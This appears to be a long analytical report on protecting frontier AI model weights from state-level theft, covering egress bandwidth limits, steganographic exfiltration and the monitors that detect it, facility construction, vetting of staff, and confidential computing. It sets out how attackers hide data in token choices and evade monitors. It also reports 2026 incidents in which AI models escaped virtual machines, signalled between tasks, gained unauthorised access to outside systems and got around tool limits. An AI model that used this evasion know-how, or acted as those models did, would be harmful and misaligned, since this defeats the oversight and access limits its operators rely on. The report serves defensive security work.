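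AI agents produce far more text than people can read, and the draft standard is mainly for companies whose models do much of the research. Suppose 10,000 agents in an enclave each write 50 tokens a second. Sending all of this out would take 9 megabits per second, 90 times the limit. But most of it is likely to be intermediate reasoning that nobody outside needs. If only one token in a hundred leaves, the traffic falls to 90 kilobits per second, which is within the limit. To reduce traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning from answers, combining results before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. A model could also send out only a general plan for an experiment, which less capable models on the outer network would then carry out.

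The limit does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key passes through a 100-kilobit-per-second connection in less than three milliseconds, and a ten-page description of a new training method would take only a few seconds. Distillation is also possible within the limit, since sending a billion tokens would take about two days. For these assets, a developer has to rely on controlling who can use the system and monitoring what they do.

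### A site that serves the public

Serving the public takes much more outgoing data. A site that produces a million output tokens a second for its customers, at 18 bits each, needs a connection of 18 megabits per second, which can carry a terabyte in about five days. Slowing the connection to 100 kilobits per second would force the operator to turn away more than 99 per cent of the traffic.

Spreading the customers over more sites would slow theft from any one site, but it would also create more copies of the weights to guard. With ten sites, each could have a limit of 1.8 megabits per second, and a thief at one of them would need 51 days to take the model. A thief who got into all ten could take a tenth of the model from each and finish in five days. Getting every site's limit down to 100 kilobits per second would take 180 sites.

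The argument for the limit assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the operator needs other controls where the assumption is false. It is reasonable for internal research but false for a popular public service, so the limit cannot be the main protection for a model that a company sells to millions of people.

### Compressing and checking the answers

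Compressing the answers can make the limit tighter. A token from this vocabulary can carry at most 18 bits, but ordinary language is predictable and carries much less. If a trusted device at the boundary could compress the answers to three bits per token (an illustrative assumption), the public site would need only 3 megabits per second, and a terabyte would take 31 days to send. Weights disguised as random words would compress badly and soon exceed the limit.

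A capable thief would disguise the stolen data better by using steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks innocent. A language model often has several good choices for the next word, and an intruder who controls the server can use the stolen data to choose among them. The answers still read normally and compress well. Rinberg and colleagues cite methods that hide almost as much data as there is randomness in the text. Compression therefore limits the possible leak to the amount of randomness in the answers, which is still considerable.

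One proposed defence is to check the random choices made as a model writes. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, called the seed. A second, trusted server with the same model, request and seed should pick the same tokens. If the first server has swapped a token to carry stolen data, the two answers will differ. The second server can process a finished answer all at once, typically three to ten times faster than a model writes one, so checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it.

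Thieves can still hide some data in this way because computers don't calculate exactly. The order in which an accelerator adds up numbers can vary, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide between them, so honest servers sometimes disagree, and thieves can hide data among these disagreements. For one open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues found that less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity remained usable for a leak, with false positives below 1 per cent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the same proportion held for the public site above, the five days would become almost three years, slightly longer than with a limit of 100 kilobits.

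A bound of this kind helps only if the operator acts on the alarms, and the results on alarms are more mixed. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a simple policy that raises an alarm as soon as Rinberg and colleagues' method classifies one token as dangerous. The policy raised an alarm on nearly every stream of honest traffic and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this result counts against one way of using their method more than against the method itself.

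The replacement monitor builds up evidence over many answers. It measures how close the tie was between tokens that disagree, because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one disagreement. Rounding can rarely explain a disagreement between tokens that were not nearly tied. The monitor starts with an evidence score of one. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above one if the answer looks more suspicious than honest traffic usually does, or by a number below one if it does not. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. With the settings in the experiment, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the monitor runs.

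Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried this on four open models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. The monitor detected every thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is much harder to detect because they can see which tokens are almost tied and change only those. The monitor detected every such attack on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but none on another, even at 0.030 bits.

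At 0.030 bits per token, the public site would leak about 30 kilobits per second, so stealing a terabyte would take more than eight years. But that rate is enough to steal a small secret. A 256-bit key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, the length of a few long answers, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key.

These results make serving the public at high security look more achievable than the bandwidth arithmetic alone suggests. However, they come from models with at most 32 billion weights, and each deployment has its own pattern of rounding errors. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if customers keep asking the same mix of questions as during calibration. That is unlikely on a public service, so the operator would have to recalibrate regularly. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights and must be at least as secure as the servers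 it checks. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so at least one frontier developer is involved in the work.

### Training across several sites

The bandwidth limit causes the most trouble when a developer wants to train one model at several sites. A frontier training run needs a lot of electricity, and a developer that cannot get enough in one place may want to combine two or more data centres. The draft standard requires each weight enclave to be in a single facility. A developer can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

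No limit on outgoing data can both allow ordinary distributed training and prevent theft, because training sends so much data between machines. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, each working copy sends out two terabytes of corrections every ten seconds, as much data as the weights themselves. Two sites that exchange corrections at that rate need a connection of 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, which is 16 million times the 100-kilobit limit. A thief who gained control of that connection could remove the entire model in ten seconds. At a megabit per second, a single exchange of corrections would take about six months.

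Encryption protects data on the cable between the two sites, but it does not remove this conflict, because an intruder inside the enclave might redirect traffic before it reaches the encryptors and send it out over the fast link. A developer would have to be very confident in the security of everything between the accelerators and the cable. Thiergart and colleagues treat the security of such links as unsettled and ask for evidence either way.

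One provisional answer is to carry large transfers by hand. The developer writes the data to encrypted drives, and people take them to the other site under physical protection. This can move a lot of data, since one delivery of two terabytes a day is equivalent to a continuous connection of 185 megabits per second. Unlike with a network connection, a thief has to get hold of a drive that people are guarding and counting, and also needs the key.

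The delay is a bigger problem than the capacity. With ten-second steps, each site would complete 8,640 steps between daily deliveries, and the two copies of the model would diverge. The authors speculate that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange of corrections a day. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which a site can make for some time with slightly old weights. The authors accept that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule, or may need methods very different from current ones.

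Drives also bring back some of the risks that the air gap was supposed to remove, since each one has been outside the isolated network before it connects to the most sensitive machines. The encryption keys need to travel by a separate route, because anyone who obtains both a lost drive and its key can steal the model.

A developer that expects to train at SL5 therefore has good reason to look for a single site with enough power for the whole run, even if that site is more expensive or takes longer to connect. This matters less for a developer that only wants to run finished models, because it can deliver the weights to each site once on a drive, and the sites have little to exchange after that.

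### Two cases from 2026

In 2026, two leading developers' own AI models got online from systems that were meant to be offline. No foreign intelligence service was involved, but an intruder could also use a connection that a model can find by accident or persistence.

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet. The company paused its most advanced training for 11 days, then moved all frontier training offline and gave the models a stored copy of the web to search (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). This policy was still in force in November. This suggests that frontier training can continue without a live connection, although OpenAI has not published a measurement of how much the stored copy slows its research or weakens its models.

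According to Constantin, OpenAI cannot yet air-gap the new arrangement, because its tests and the monitoring of those tests depend on some outside connections. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens and found real flaws, including ways to escape the virtual machines meant to confine them and ways to signal between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI fixed flaws, added monitoring and said that the models had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. It expects future models to find flaws that it does not know about.

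Those flaws were in software barriers on shared hardware. Such barriers are flexible and quick to install, but they can contain undiscovered errors, and tasks that share a machine can affect each other in ways its designers did not plan. This supports the decision of Thiergart and colleagues to give the enclaves separate hardware and to limit bandwidth with a physical device. The test is also a good model for other developers, since few companies could hire enough human experts to search for so long.

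The Anthropic case was a simpler failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environments. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environments to the internet. Anthropic called this a failure of operational security as well as a problem with the models' behaviour.

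The most worrying part is that Anthropic, a leading developer, believed for roughly seven months that a system was isolated when it was not. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it because the company did not know that those tests had been online. It found the incident in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious.

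Careful testing from inside would probably have revealed the connection much sooner. A technician can try to send harmless data out of a supposedly isolated system and check whether it arrives. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues build on requires regular tests of this kind, but the operator decides how often to run them. If a partner built the environment, the developer would need to run the test itself or have someone independent do it, since the partner may also wrongly believe that the system is isolated.

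Constantin also reports that Anthropic responded on 9 October by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the same day, described less serious behaviour, including cases in which Claude got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Such limits rely on software to distinguish permitted from forbidden traffic on a live connection. Removing the connection makes this filtering unnecessary, but someone still has to check periodically that it has not been reconnected.

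## The building, its utilities and the people inside

An air-gapped site still needs doors, pipes, power lines and staff, and an attacker can use any of them. The US government has long protected rooms against foreign intelligence services, and its rules for SCIFs, the rooms or buildings it accredits for highly classified intelligence, come from a directive, ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their draft standard on a selection of these rules. They divide a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A reception desk or a canteen can be in a Black Zone. Every machine on the isolated network and every desk from which someone can use it must be in a Red Zone.

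The construction manual for SCIFs is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). It tells the owner to agree security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts.

### From the fence to the rack

The table lists the main measures in the order a visitor would meet them. The last column is a judgement about building work, not a rule from the draft.

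| Measure | Attack it answers | When the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fence, gates and patrolled land | Intruders and nearby listeners | Before buying the land |
| Entry vestibule | Slipping in behind someone, using a borrowed badge | At the design stage, though a builder can add one if there is room |
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Break-ins, hidden openings, eavesdropping | Before construction |
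| No windows | Watching screens, picking up light or radio signals | Before construction |
| Alarms and guards | Entry that nobody sees | Sensors can come later, but guard posts need a place in the plan |
| Power conditioning | Reading the machines' activity from the power line | Before ordering electrical equipment |
| Shielding | Leaking emissions, hidden transmitters | Before construction for rooms, later for racks |
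| Protected cabling | Tapping cables between buildings | Before digging the trenches |

The fence is part of what the SCIF rules call security in depth, which means outer layers that make guards more likely to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the protected room. Fenced compounds with controlled gates, military bases and buildings with their own access controls all count. Where such layers exist, the accrediting official may accept lighter walls and a slower response to alarms.

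Everyone enters the Red Zone through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. Sensors check that only one person is inside, and each person must give more than one proof of identity. The draft also calls for vestibules at exits, which give guards a chance to stop someone carrying out a drive or an accelerator.

The enclosure has to continue above any suspended ceiling and below any raised floor. For a SCIF with outer layers of security, the manual suggests a wall of three sheets of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation in the cavity and sealant at the top and bottom. If there are no outer layers of security, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood to the wall. The strongest option is a vault with at least eight inches of reinforced concrete on every side. Most of these walls are meant to stop people from listening or getting in unnoticed. A plasterboard wall would give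 little protection against explosives, so a developer that fears sabotage as well as theft needs stronger walls than those of an ordinary SCIF.

A wall also has to delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive. Thiergart and colleagues take two response times from the SCIF rules, 15 minutes if staff lock the secrets in approved containers and 5 minutes if they leave them in the open. An AI hall is closer to the second case, since running accelerators hold the weights in memory and staff can't lock them away. A guard driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in five minutes, not counting the time spent getting through doors. A large campus therefore needs several guard posts, and sensors far enough out to alert the guards before an intruder reaches the wall.

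### Emissions and power lines

All working electronics give off weak radio signals, which can reveal something about the data they process. The US government calls its standards and methods for preventing such leaks TEMPEST. Under the draft, a Red Zone needs radio shielding around the whole perimeter, and all equipment inside must use wired connections. Machines in the weight enclaves also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz.

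A reduction of 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. In open air, power falls with the square of the distance, so achieving the same reduction through distance alone would mean moving the listener from 10 metres away to 1,000 kilometres. Moving the listener to 1 kilometre gives 40 decibels. Owning the surrounding land therefore helps but cannot replace the shielding. The SCIF manual accounts for land by including a test of whether signals are still too strong at the edge of the area the owner can inspect, which in a leased hall may end at the wall.

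An attacker is very unlikely to reconstruct a trillion weights from stray emissions when thousands of accelerators are transmitting at once. An encryption key is a more plausible target because it is short. Shielding also blocks signals from a transmitter hidden in the equipment, and this may be its most important use. The limit on the enclave's outgoing cable would not slow a hidden radio. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might vary its machine's emissions to send messages.

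It is undecided whether racks inside a shielded room need the full 100 decibels of shielding. This matters to the people who run the hall because a rack's shielding only works while its door is shut, and technicians have to open the door for every repair.

The power line can leak information too, since a machine draws more current when it works harder. Filters remove the fast variations, which carry the most detail, but let slow ones through. Somebody with access to the substation might therefore still see when a training run starts, stops or pauses to save a checkpoint. Batteries can hide these changes. If a hall's demand drops by 50 megawatts for one second, the batteries have to absorb only about 14 kilowatt-hours, although at a rate of 50 megawatts. This leak reveals the timing of the work and almost nothing about the weights, so a developer might reasonably fix it last.

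### An office standard at a hundred megawatts

The SCIF manual mostly covers rooms where people read, talk and store documents. Builders following it should keep openings in the floor and ceiling to a minimum. This is easy in an office but harder in an AI hall, where all the electricity used turns into heat that has to be removed.

A 100-megawatt hall cooled by outside air needs about 5,500 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 15 °C on the way through. If the air enters at 5 metres per second, the intakes would cover 1,100 square metres, about four tennis courts, and the exhausts would need the same area. If water removes the heat instead and warms by 10 °C, the hall needs 2.4 cubic metres of water per second, and the supply pipes need a total cross-section of about one square metre.

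Water cooling therefore makes a sealed hall far more practical. The air inside can circulate over water-cooled coils, so only the pipes and a small supply of fresh air for the staff have to cross the wall. A metal honeycomb over the fresh-air duct lets air through but blocks radio waves too long for its cells. In theory, cells 5 millimetres wide and about 2 centimetres deep weaken a 10-gigahertz signal by 100 decibels. One established way to stop the pipes from carrying signals out is to bring them through a single metal plate and bond each one to it electrically. A developer has to choose the cooling system before it designs the walls, and an air-cooled hall would be very hard to convert.

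Power lines cause a similar difficulty. Supplying 100 megawatts at 415 volts, a common voltage for servers, requires about 139,000 amps. If each set of filters handles 1,000 amps, the hall needs about 140 sets. Supplying the power at 33,000 volts reduces the current to about 1,750 amps, but the transformers then have to be inside the protected area, where their maintenance crews need escorts.

Deliveries also continue for as long as the site operates. If a site has 100,000 accelerators and replaces 5 per cent of them each year, technicians swap about 14 a day, as well as cables, pumps and power supplies. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation on defending an AI data centre against a state, lists human presence and material flow among the basic design choices, alongside connectivity and availability. A developer can reduce the traffic by keeping a large stock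 of spare parts on site and having its staff inspect them in batches. It can also place the equipment that fails most often, such as pumps, outside the Red Zone.

Vetting and searching construction workers may be the hardest part to scale. It is easier to hide a device in a wall before the concrete sets than afterwards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a construction security plan before the owner awards a contract. It prefers American companies with American workers, and suggests identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches. On a site with 5,000 workers, searching everyone for two minutes would take 167 hours of guards' time each morning. If guards search one person in twenty instead, somebody who carries in a single device has a 95 per cent chance of getting through. A more realistic plan is to inspect the outer structure thoroughly once the large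 workforce has finished it, and then admit only a small vetted crew to fit out the Red Zones. This takes longer, and the inspection might miss a device inside solid concrete.

The US Defense Department's design criteria for SCIFs, *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), have separate sections on protecting a facility's location and its TEMPEST weaknesses. A developer cannot hide the location of a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts, but it can keep the floor plans secret, including which hall contains the weight enclave.

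Despite these strains, the SCIF rules give engineers some room to adapt, because the accrediting official can approve a non-standard method if it protects at least as well as the standard one. But settling every large opening case by case would be slow, and two officials might decide differently. Thiergart and colleagues therefore expect that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additional rules for AI data centres. The Security Industry Association (2026), a US trade body, reports that the directive is already being modernised. It also says compliance is expensive enough that most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which of their secure areas were critical.

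The proposed adaptation is called AI705. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force was due to present it at NIST's July 2026 workshop as an overlay on ICD 705, covering secure work areas and protection against emissions. No draft appears to be public yet. To be useful to builders, it would have to specify how much shielding belongs at the rack and how much at the room, how large pipes and power lines may cross the perimeter, and which alarm response time applies to a hall that runs around the clock. Until then, developers that start building have to guess at these requirements, and the safest approach is to leave spare floor strength, ceiling height and space around the halls.

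### The computers that run power and cooling

Small industrial computers control the pumps, valves, chillers, circuit breakers and generators. FAI notes that these systems matter more when the attacker is a state. An intruder who controls them could stop the pumps while the control-room screens show normal readings. A company worried only about theft might neglect these computers.

The operators would have little time to react. If a cooling loop holds 500 cubic metres of water and a 100-megawatt hall keeps running, the water warms by 10 °C in about three and a half minutes. Accelerators generally slow down or switch themselves off before they overheat, so the attack would probably interrupt work without ruining the hall. But an attacker could do this repeatedly, and a training run that stops every few days may never finish. Setting off the fire suppression system could do more lasting damage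 if it releases water.

Some of the best defences here are simple. Mechanical safety devices can limit temperature and pressure even if the software fails, and staff can practise running the plant by hand. The controllers can sit on their own network with no connection to their manufacturers, who often want remote access for maintenance. If an outside engineer needs the readings, a data diode can send them out without letting commands in.

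It is less obvious whether this network belongs in a Black Zone. Keeping it away from the weights protects them from an intruder who enters through a chiller. However, detailed readings of each rack's power use are a side channel, so the meters near the accelerators need the same protection as the machines they measure. There is also commercial pressure to connect computing and cooling. One talk on the NIST workshop's programme concerned AI agents that manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. Such a system could save electricity, but it needs the kind of link that strict separation forbids. At SL5, the developer should probably keep the two separate, even if that uses more electricity.

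### Where to build

A good location has enough land for a wide perimeter, no close neighbours, and more than one source of power. The last condition is hard to meet because the transmission lines run for many kilometres outside the fence. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. This equipment usually stands outdoors, where a rifle or a small drone can reach it. Walls and spare transformers help, but a developer that relies on a single substation remains vulnerable however well it secures the inside of the hall.

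Iran's drone strikes of March 2026 on Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain show how much damage a military attack can do. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are supposed to fail independently. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its redundancy was designed to withstand. Most customers had already moved, some by using backups.

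TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports Iran's announcement in July of a cruise missile attack. The AWS statements that Markovic quotes confirm the drone damage and the lost data but do not mention missiles, so the only support for the July attack is Iran's own claim.

A frontier developer has to keep at least one encrypted copy of its weights in a different region, because copies in neighbouring buildings do not protect against a war, even though every extra copy gives thieves another target. With that copy, a developer whose only large training site was destroyed would still have its model, but it might wait years for somewhere to train the next one.

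Hardening can reduce the danger. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground halls, jamming and air defence, but warns that these measures are costly and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. These would protect the accelerators, but would still depend on the surface for power and for getting rid of heat.

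Before the strikes, the American debate about the Gulf focused more on who would control the chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government continue to develop secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing. Those safeguards would not protect the data centres from a third country's drones. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, although officials had announced it as the first tenant. The article does not establish that the strikes caused the delay.

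Building abroad also brings problems in peacetime. The host government may have legal powers to demand data or changes to the site's operations, and Brookings notes that even close allies' laws may not fit American interests. For sites outside the United States, the SCIF rules require outer security layers and set further requirements for buying, transporting and storing construction materials. A commercial developer would struggle to follow these rules for an entire campus. As a more modest minimum, Lawfare suggests that companies handling frontier AI abroad should know who their neighbours are.

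An American location is not automatically safe. A commentary on Defense.info argues that the weakness exposed in the Gulf is even more concentrated a few miles from the Pentagon. It adds that a data centre which contributes to military activity makes the commercial work beside it a liability. According to Brookings, Iranian state media gave a similar reason for the attack in Bahrain. A drone launched from a nearby van could reach a site in Virginia as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. But an American site is much harder to hit repeatedly with military weapons, and American police and courts can act against people who prepare an attack. These are strong reasons to train frontier models in the United States. Training can also be done far from users, so a remote site has few disadvantages. The choice of location for an inference site that serves foreign customers depends more on which models it holds.

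### Five levels of access

A foreign intelligence service can get past physical barriers by bribing or threatening an employee, or by getting its own agent hired. To counter this, Thiergart and colleagues propose that the company assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to models and critical equipment. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels.

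Access levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance form. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. Staff at SenL-3 and above have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 and above must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring increases with the level, from periodic criminal checks and account audits to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most restricted systems.

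NIST's general catalogue of controls, which the draft quotes, reports compelling evidence that workplace conflicts and growing resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime. An alert manager may therefore notice more than the software does. But using personnel records to look for these signs raises privacy concerns, and employees who feel treated as suspects may become resentful themselves.

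Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Two people, including a custodian, must also approve operations on the weights. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

The two-person rule is expensive. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so a site that needs ten pairs at any moment needs about 100 people with the highest clearance. The rule works well against a single insider but less well against two. If two of the 100 work for the same foreign service and the employer pairs staff at random, they would be paired after 165 days on average, because there are 4,950 possible pairs and the site forms 30 a day over three shifts. The SL5 attacker can spend years on an operation, so the rule is more likely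 to delay two such insiders than to stop them. Random pairing is still much better than letting colleagues choose their shifts, but the site also needs cameras, logs and searches to guard against insiders who are paired together.

Version 0.1 describes SenL-5 as a level for a small group of custodians, but also requires it for unescorted entry to any Red Zone. Since every desk on the isolated network is in a Red Zone, a researcher at SenL-4 would need a SenL-5 escort all day. Either most researchers and technicians would receive the highest clearance, making it less meaningful, or custodians would spend their time escorting colleagues. A later version could fix this by separating permission to enter an office from permission to enter a weight enclave.

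Red Zones have no windows, mobile phones or video calls, in researchers' offices as well as machine halls, and some good researchers would refuse to work there. The rules also cannot control what people remember, so a researcher who leaves can take a training method with them without breaking into anything.

### Whether a private employer can vet well enough

A company can check an applicant's criminal record, employment, qualifications and some financial history, but it cannot search intelligence agencies' files, the most likely place to find evidence that the applicant has met a foreign handler. Lying to an employer normally leads at worst to dismissal, whereas lying on the government's security clearance form is a federal crime. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act also bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors, though the value of those tests is disputed.

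State law can also limit how closely a developer monitors its staff, depending on where its offices are. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois as places where the planned monitoring may not be feasible. California regulates background reports and gives employees rights over their personal data, and Illinois restricts the collection of fingerprints and face scans, which many secure doors use. The company may also have no reliable way to check foreign employees' records in their home countries. It generally cannot avoid this problem by hiring only citizens, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship unless another law or a government contract requires it.

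These limits underlie the argument that only a state can vet people adequately against another state. Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest approximation of government clearances that is feasible in the private sector, but leave open whether it is enough. They suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal powers. Nevo also includes personnel security in the proposed national programme.

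The argument is convincing about information, because no number of company interviews can make up for a warning from an agency that already suspects an applicant. It is less convincing as a case for putting all staff through full government clearance. Clearance reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since cleared officials have also spied for foreign powers. It can also take many months, and it would exclude most of the foreign researchers on whom AI companies depend. The government could instead check only the custodians and the technicians who enter the enclaves, while the company vets everyone else. This depends on keeping the government-checked group small, which the current draft makes difficult.

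## Securing chips, components and suppliers

A technician who has passed every background check can still install a server that somebody altered before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the accelerators in a weight enclave to protect the model even when an attacker controls the host processor. The technology for this is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing, even from the machine's operator. Current products partly meet this goal, but Intel and AMD, which make most host processors, do not promise protection against someone who can open the server. Researchers have defeated both companies' protections with a device that costs less than $200 to build.

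### What an accelerator must do

An accelerator first needs an identity that nobody can copy. The maker gives each chip a unique secret key during manufacturing, for example by burning it into tiny fuses. A dedicated part of the chip stores the key where the host computer cannot read it.

The key makes attestation possible, meaning that a chip can give cryptographic evidence of what it is and what software it runs. As the accelerator starts up, it calculates a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends the accelerator a random number, which it signs together with the fingerprints. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old reply. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's records and the fingerprints against a list of approved software. If both match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

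The accelerator also has to control access to its own memory. It must block the host's access before decrypting anything, and restore it only after encrypting the results. An intruder with full control of the host must not be able to override these controls. The links between accelerators need encryption too, because the model is spread over many chips.

Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerator to reject any program without a valid signature and any firmware that the chip's maker has not signed. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the chip's other protections, so an attacker who replaced it could switch those protections off.

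The weights have to be readable inside the accelerator because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale. The draft standard calls for tamper protection wherever the weights are readable. For instance, a chip might erase its keys if it detects someone opening its casing. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND also expects confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 to include protection against physical attacks.

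### One weight file on its way to the accelerators

Suppose a two-terabyte file of encrypted weights must be loaded from storage onto 16 accelerators, with 125 gigabytes on each. With NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the host first sets up a confidential virtual machine, a separate environment on the host processor with encrypted memory that the operator's software cannot read. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The virtual machine and the accelerators both provide attestations. NVIDIA says the model's decryption keys can then go into the virtual machine, where a program decrypts the file and sends the weights to the accelerators through an encrypted channel.

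*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two versions of the encrypted channel that carries weights from the processor to the accelerator. In one, software encrypts the weights again and places them in an unprotected part of the host's memory, where the accelerator collects them. In the other, hardware at both ends encrypts the connection. This avoids the extra copying through unprotected memory, but the processor, the accelerator and any switch between them must all support it.

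Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an arrangement in which only the accelerator can get the key. The host forwards the encrypted file but cannot read it. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming that the accelerators encrypt their links to each other.

| Place | Key goes to the host's virtual machine | Key goes only to the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Encrypted |
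| Host processor | Readable | Encrypted |
| Host memory | Encrypted by the processor | Still in the file's own encryption |
| Connection to the accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory and cores | Readable | Readable |
| Links to other accelerators | Encrypted | Encrypted |

The host processor is a bad place for readable weights because it runs a lot of software and its memory is often on removable modules. Training increases the exposure because each checkpoint might pass through the host on its way to storage.

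### Blackwell and its successor

Blackwell already meets several of the requirements. It has a fused identity key and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links from the processor to the accelerators and between accelerators, with keys that the accelerator releases only after attestation succeeds.

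Thiergart and colleagues identify two gaps. Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the host processor's protected environment, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. NVIDIA's own paper confirms that the design requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of the design, adds that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the accelerator. An intruder who breaks into the virtual machine therefore gets the weights passing through it and control over the chip meant to protect them.

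The next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 accelerators and 36 host processors. NVIDIA says that the rack is in full production. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it should also run at close to its unencrypted speed. Operators are more likely to leave encryption on if it slows the rack only slightly.

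Vera Rubin still seems to depend on a trustworthy host. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA, in a briefing, credited the rack-wide protection to the confidential-computing feature of the host processor, Vera. NVIDIA now makes both the host processor and the GPU, so it can design them together and fix flaws in either. Encrypting every connection also makes it harder to tap a wire inside the rack. How much harder depends on whether the encryption hides repetition in the data and detects old data being replayed. The memory encryption on recent Intel and AMD servers does neither, and researchers have exploited both weaknesses.

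NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, whereas the draft standard calls for continuous verification with tamper-evident logs. A check at start-up gives little assurance weeks into a run. An air-gapped site also cannot use NVIDIA's online verification service. NVIDIA lists a local verifier among its software, but staff would still have to carry in updates, including warnings about keys that are no longer trustworthy.

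### Physical attacks on host processors

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work cited about $170,000 for a comparable set-up. The attack worked because the processor encrypts the same data in the same way each time, so patterns in the data remain visible after encryption. Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers need up to a terabyte.

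Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false attestation for any computer, so one compromised server undermines trust in others that no one has tampered with. Without breaking into the accelerator, they also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran accelerator workloads with no protection while passing the check.

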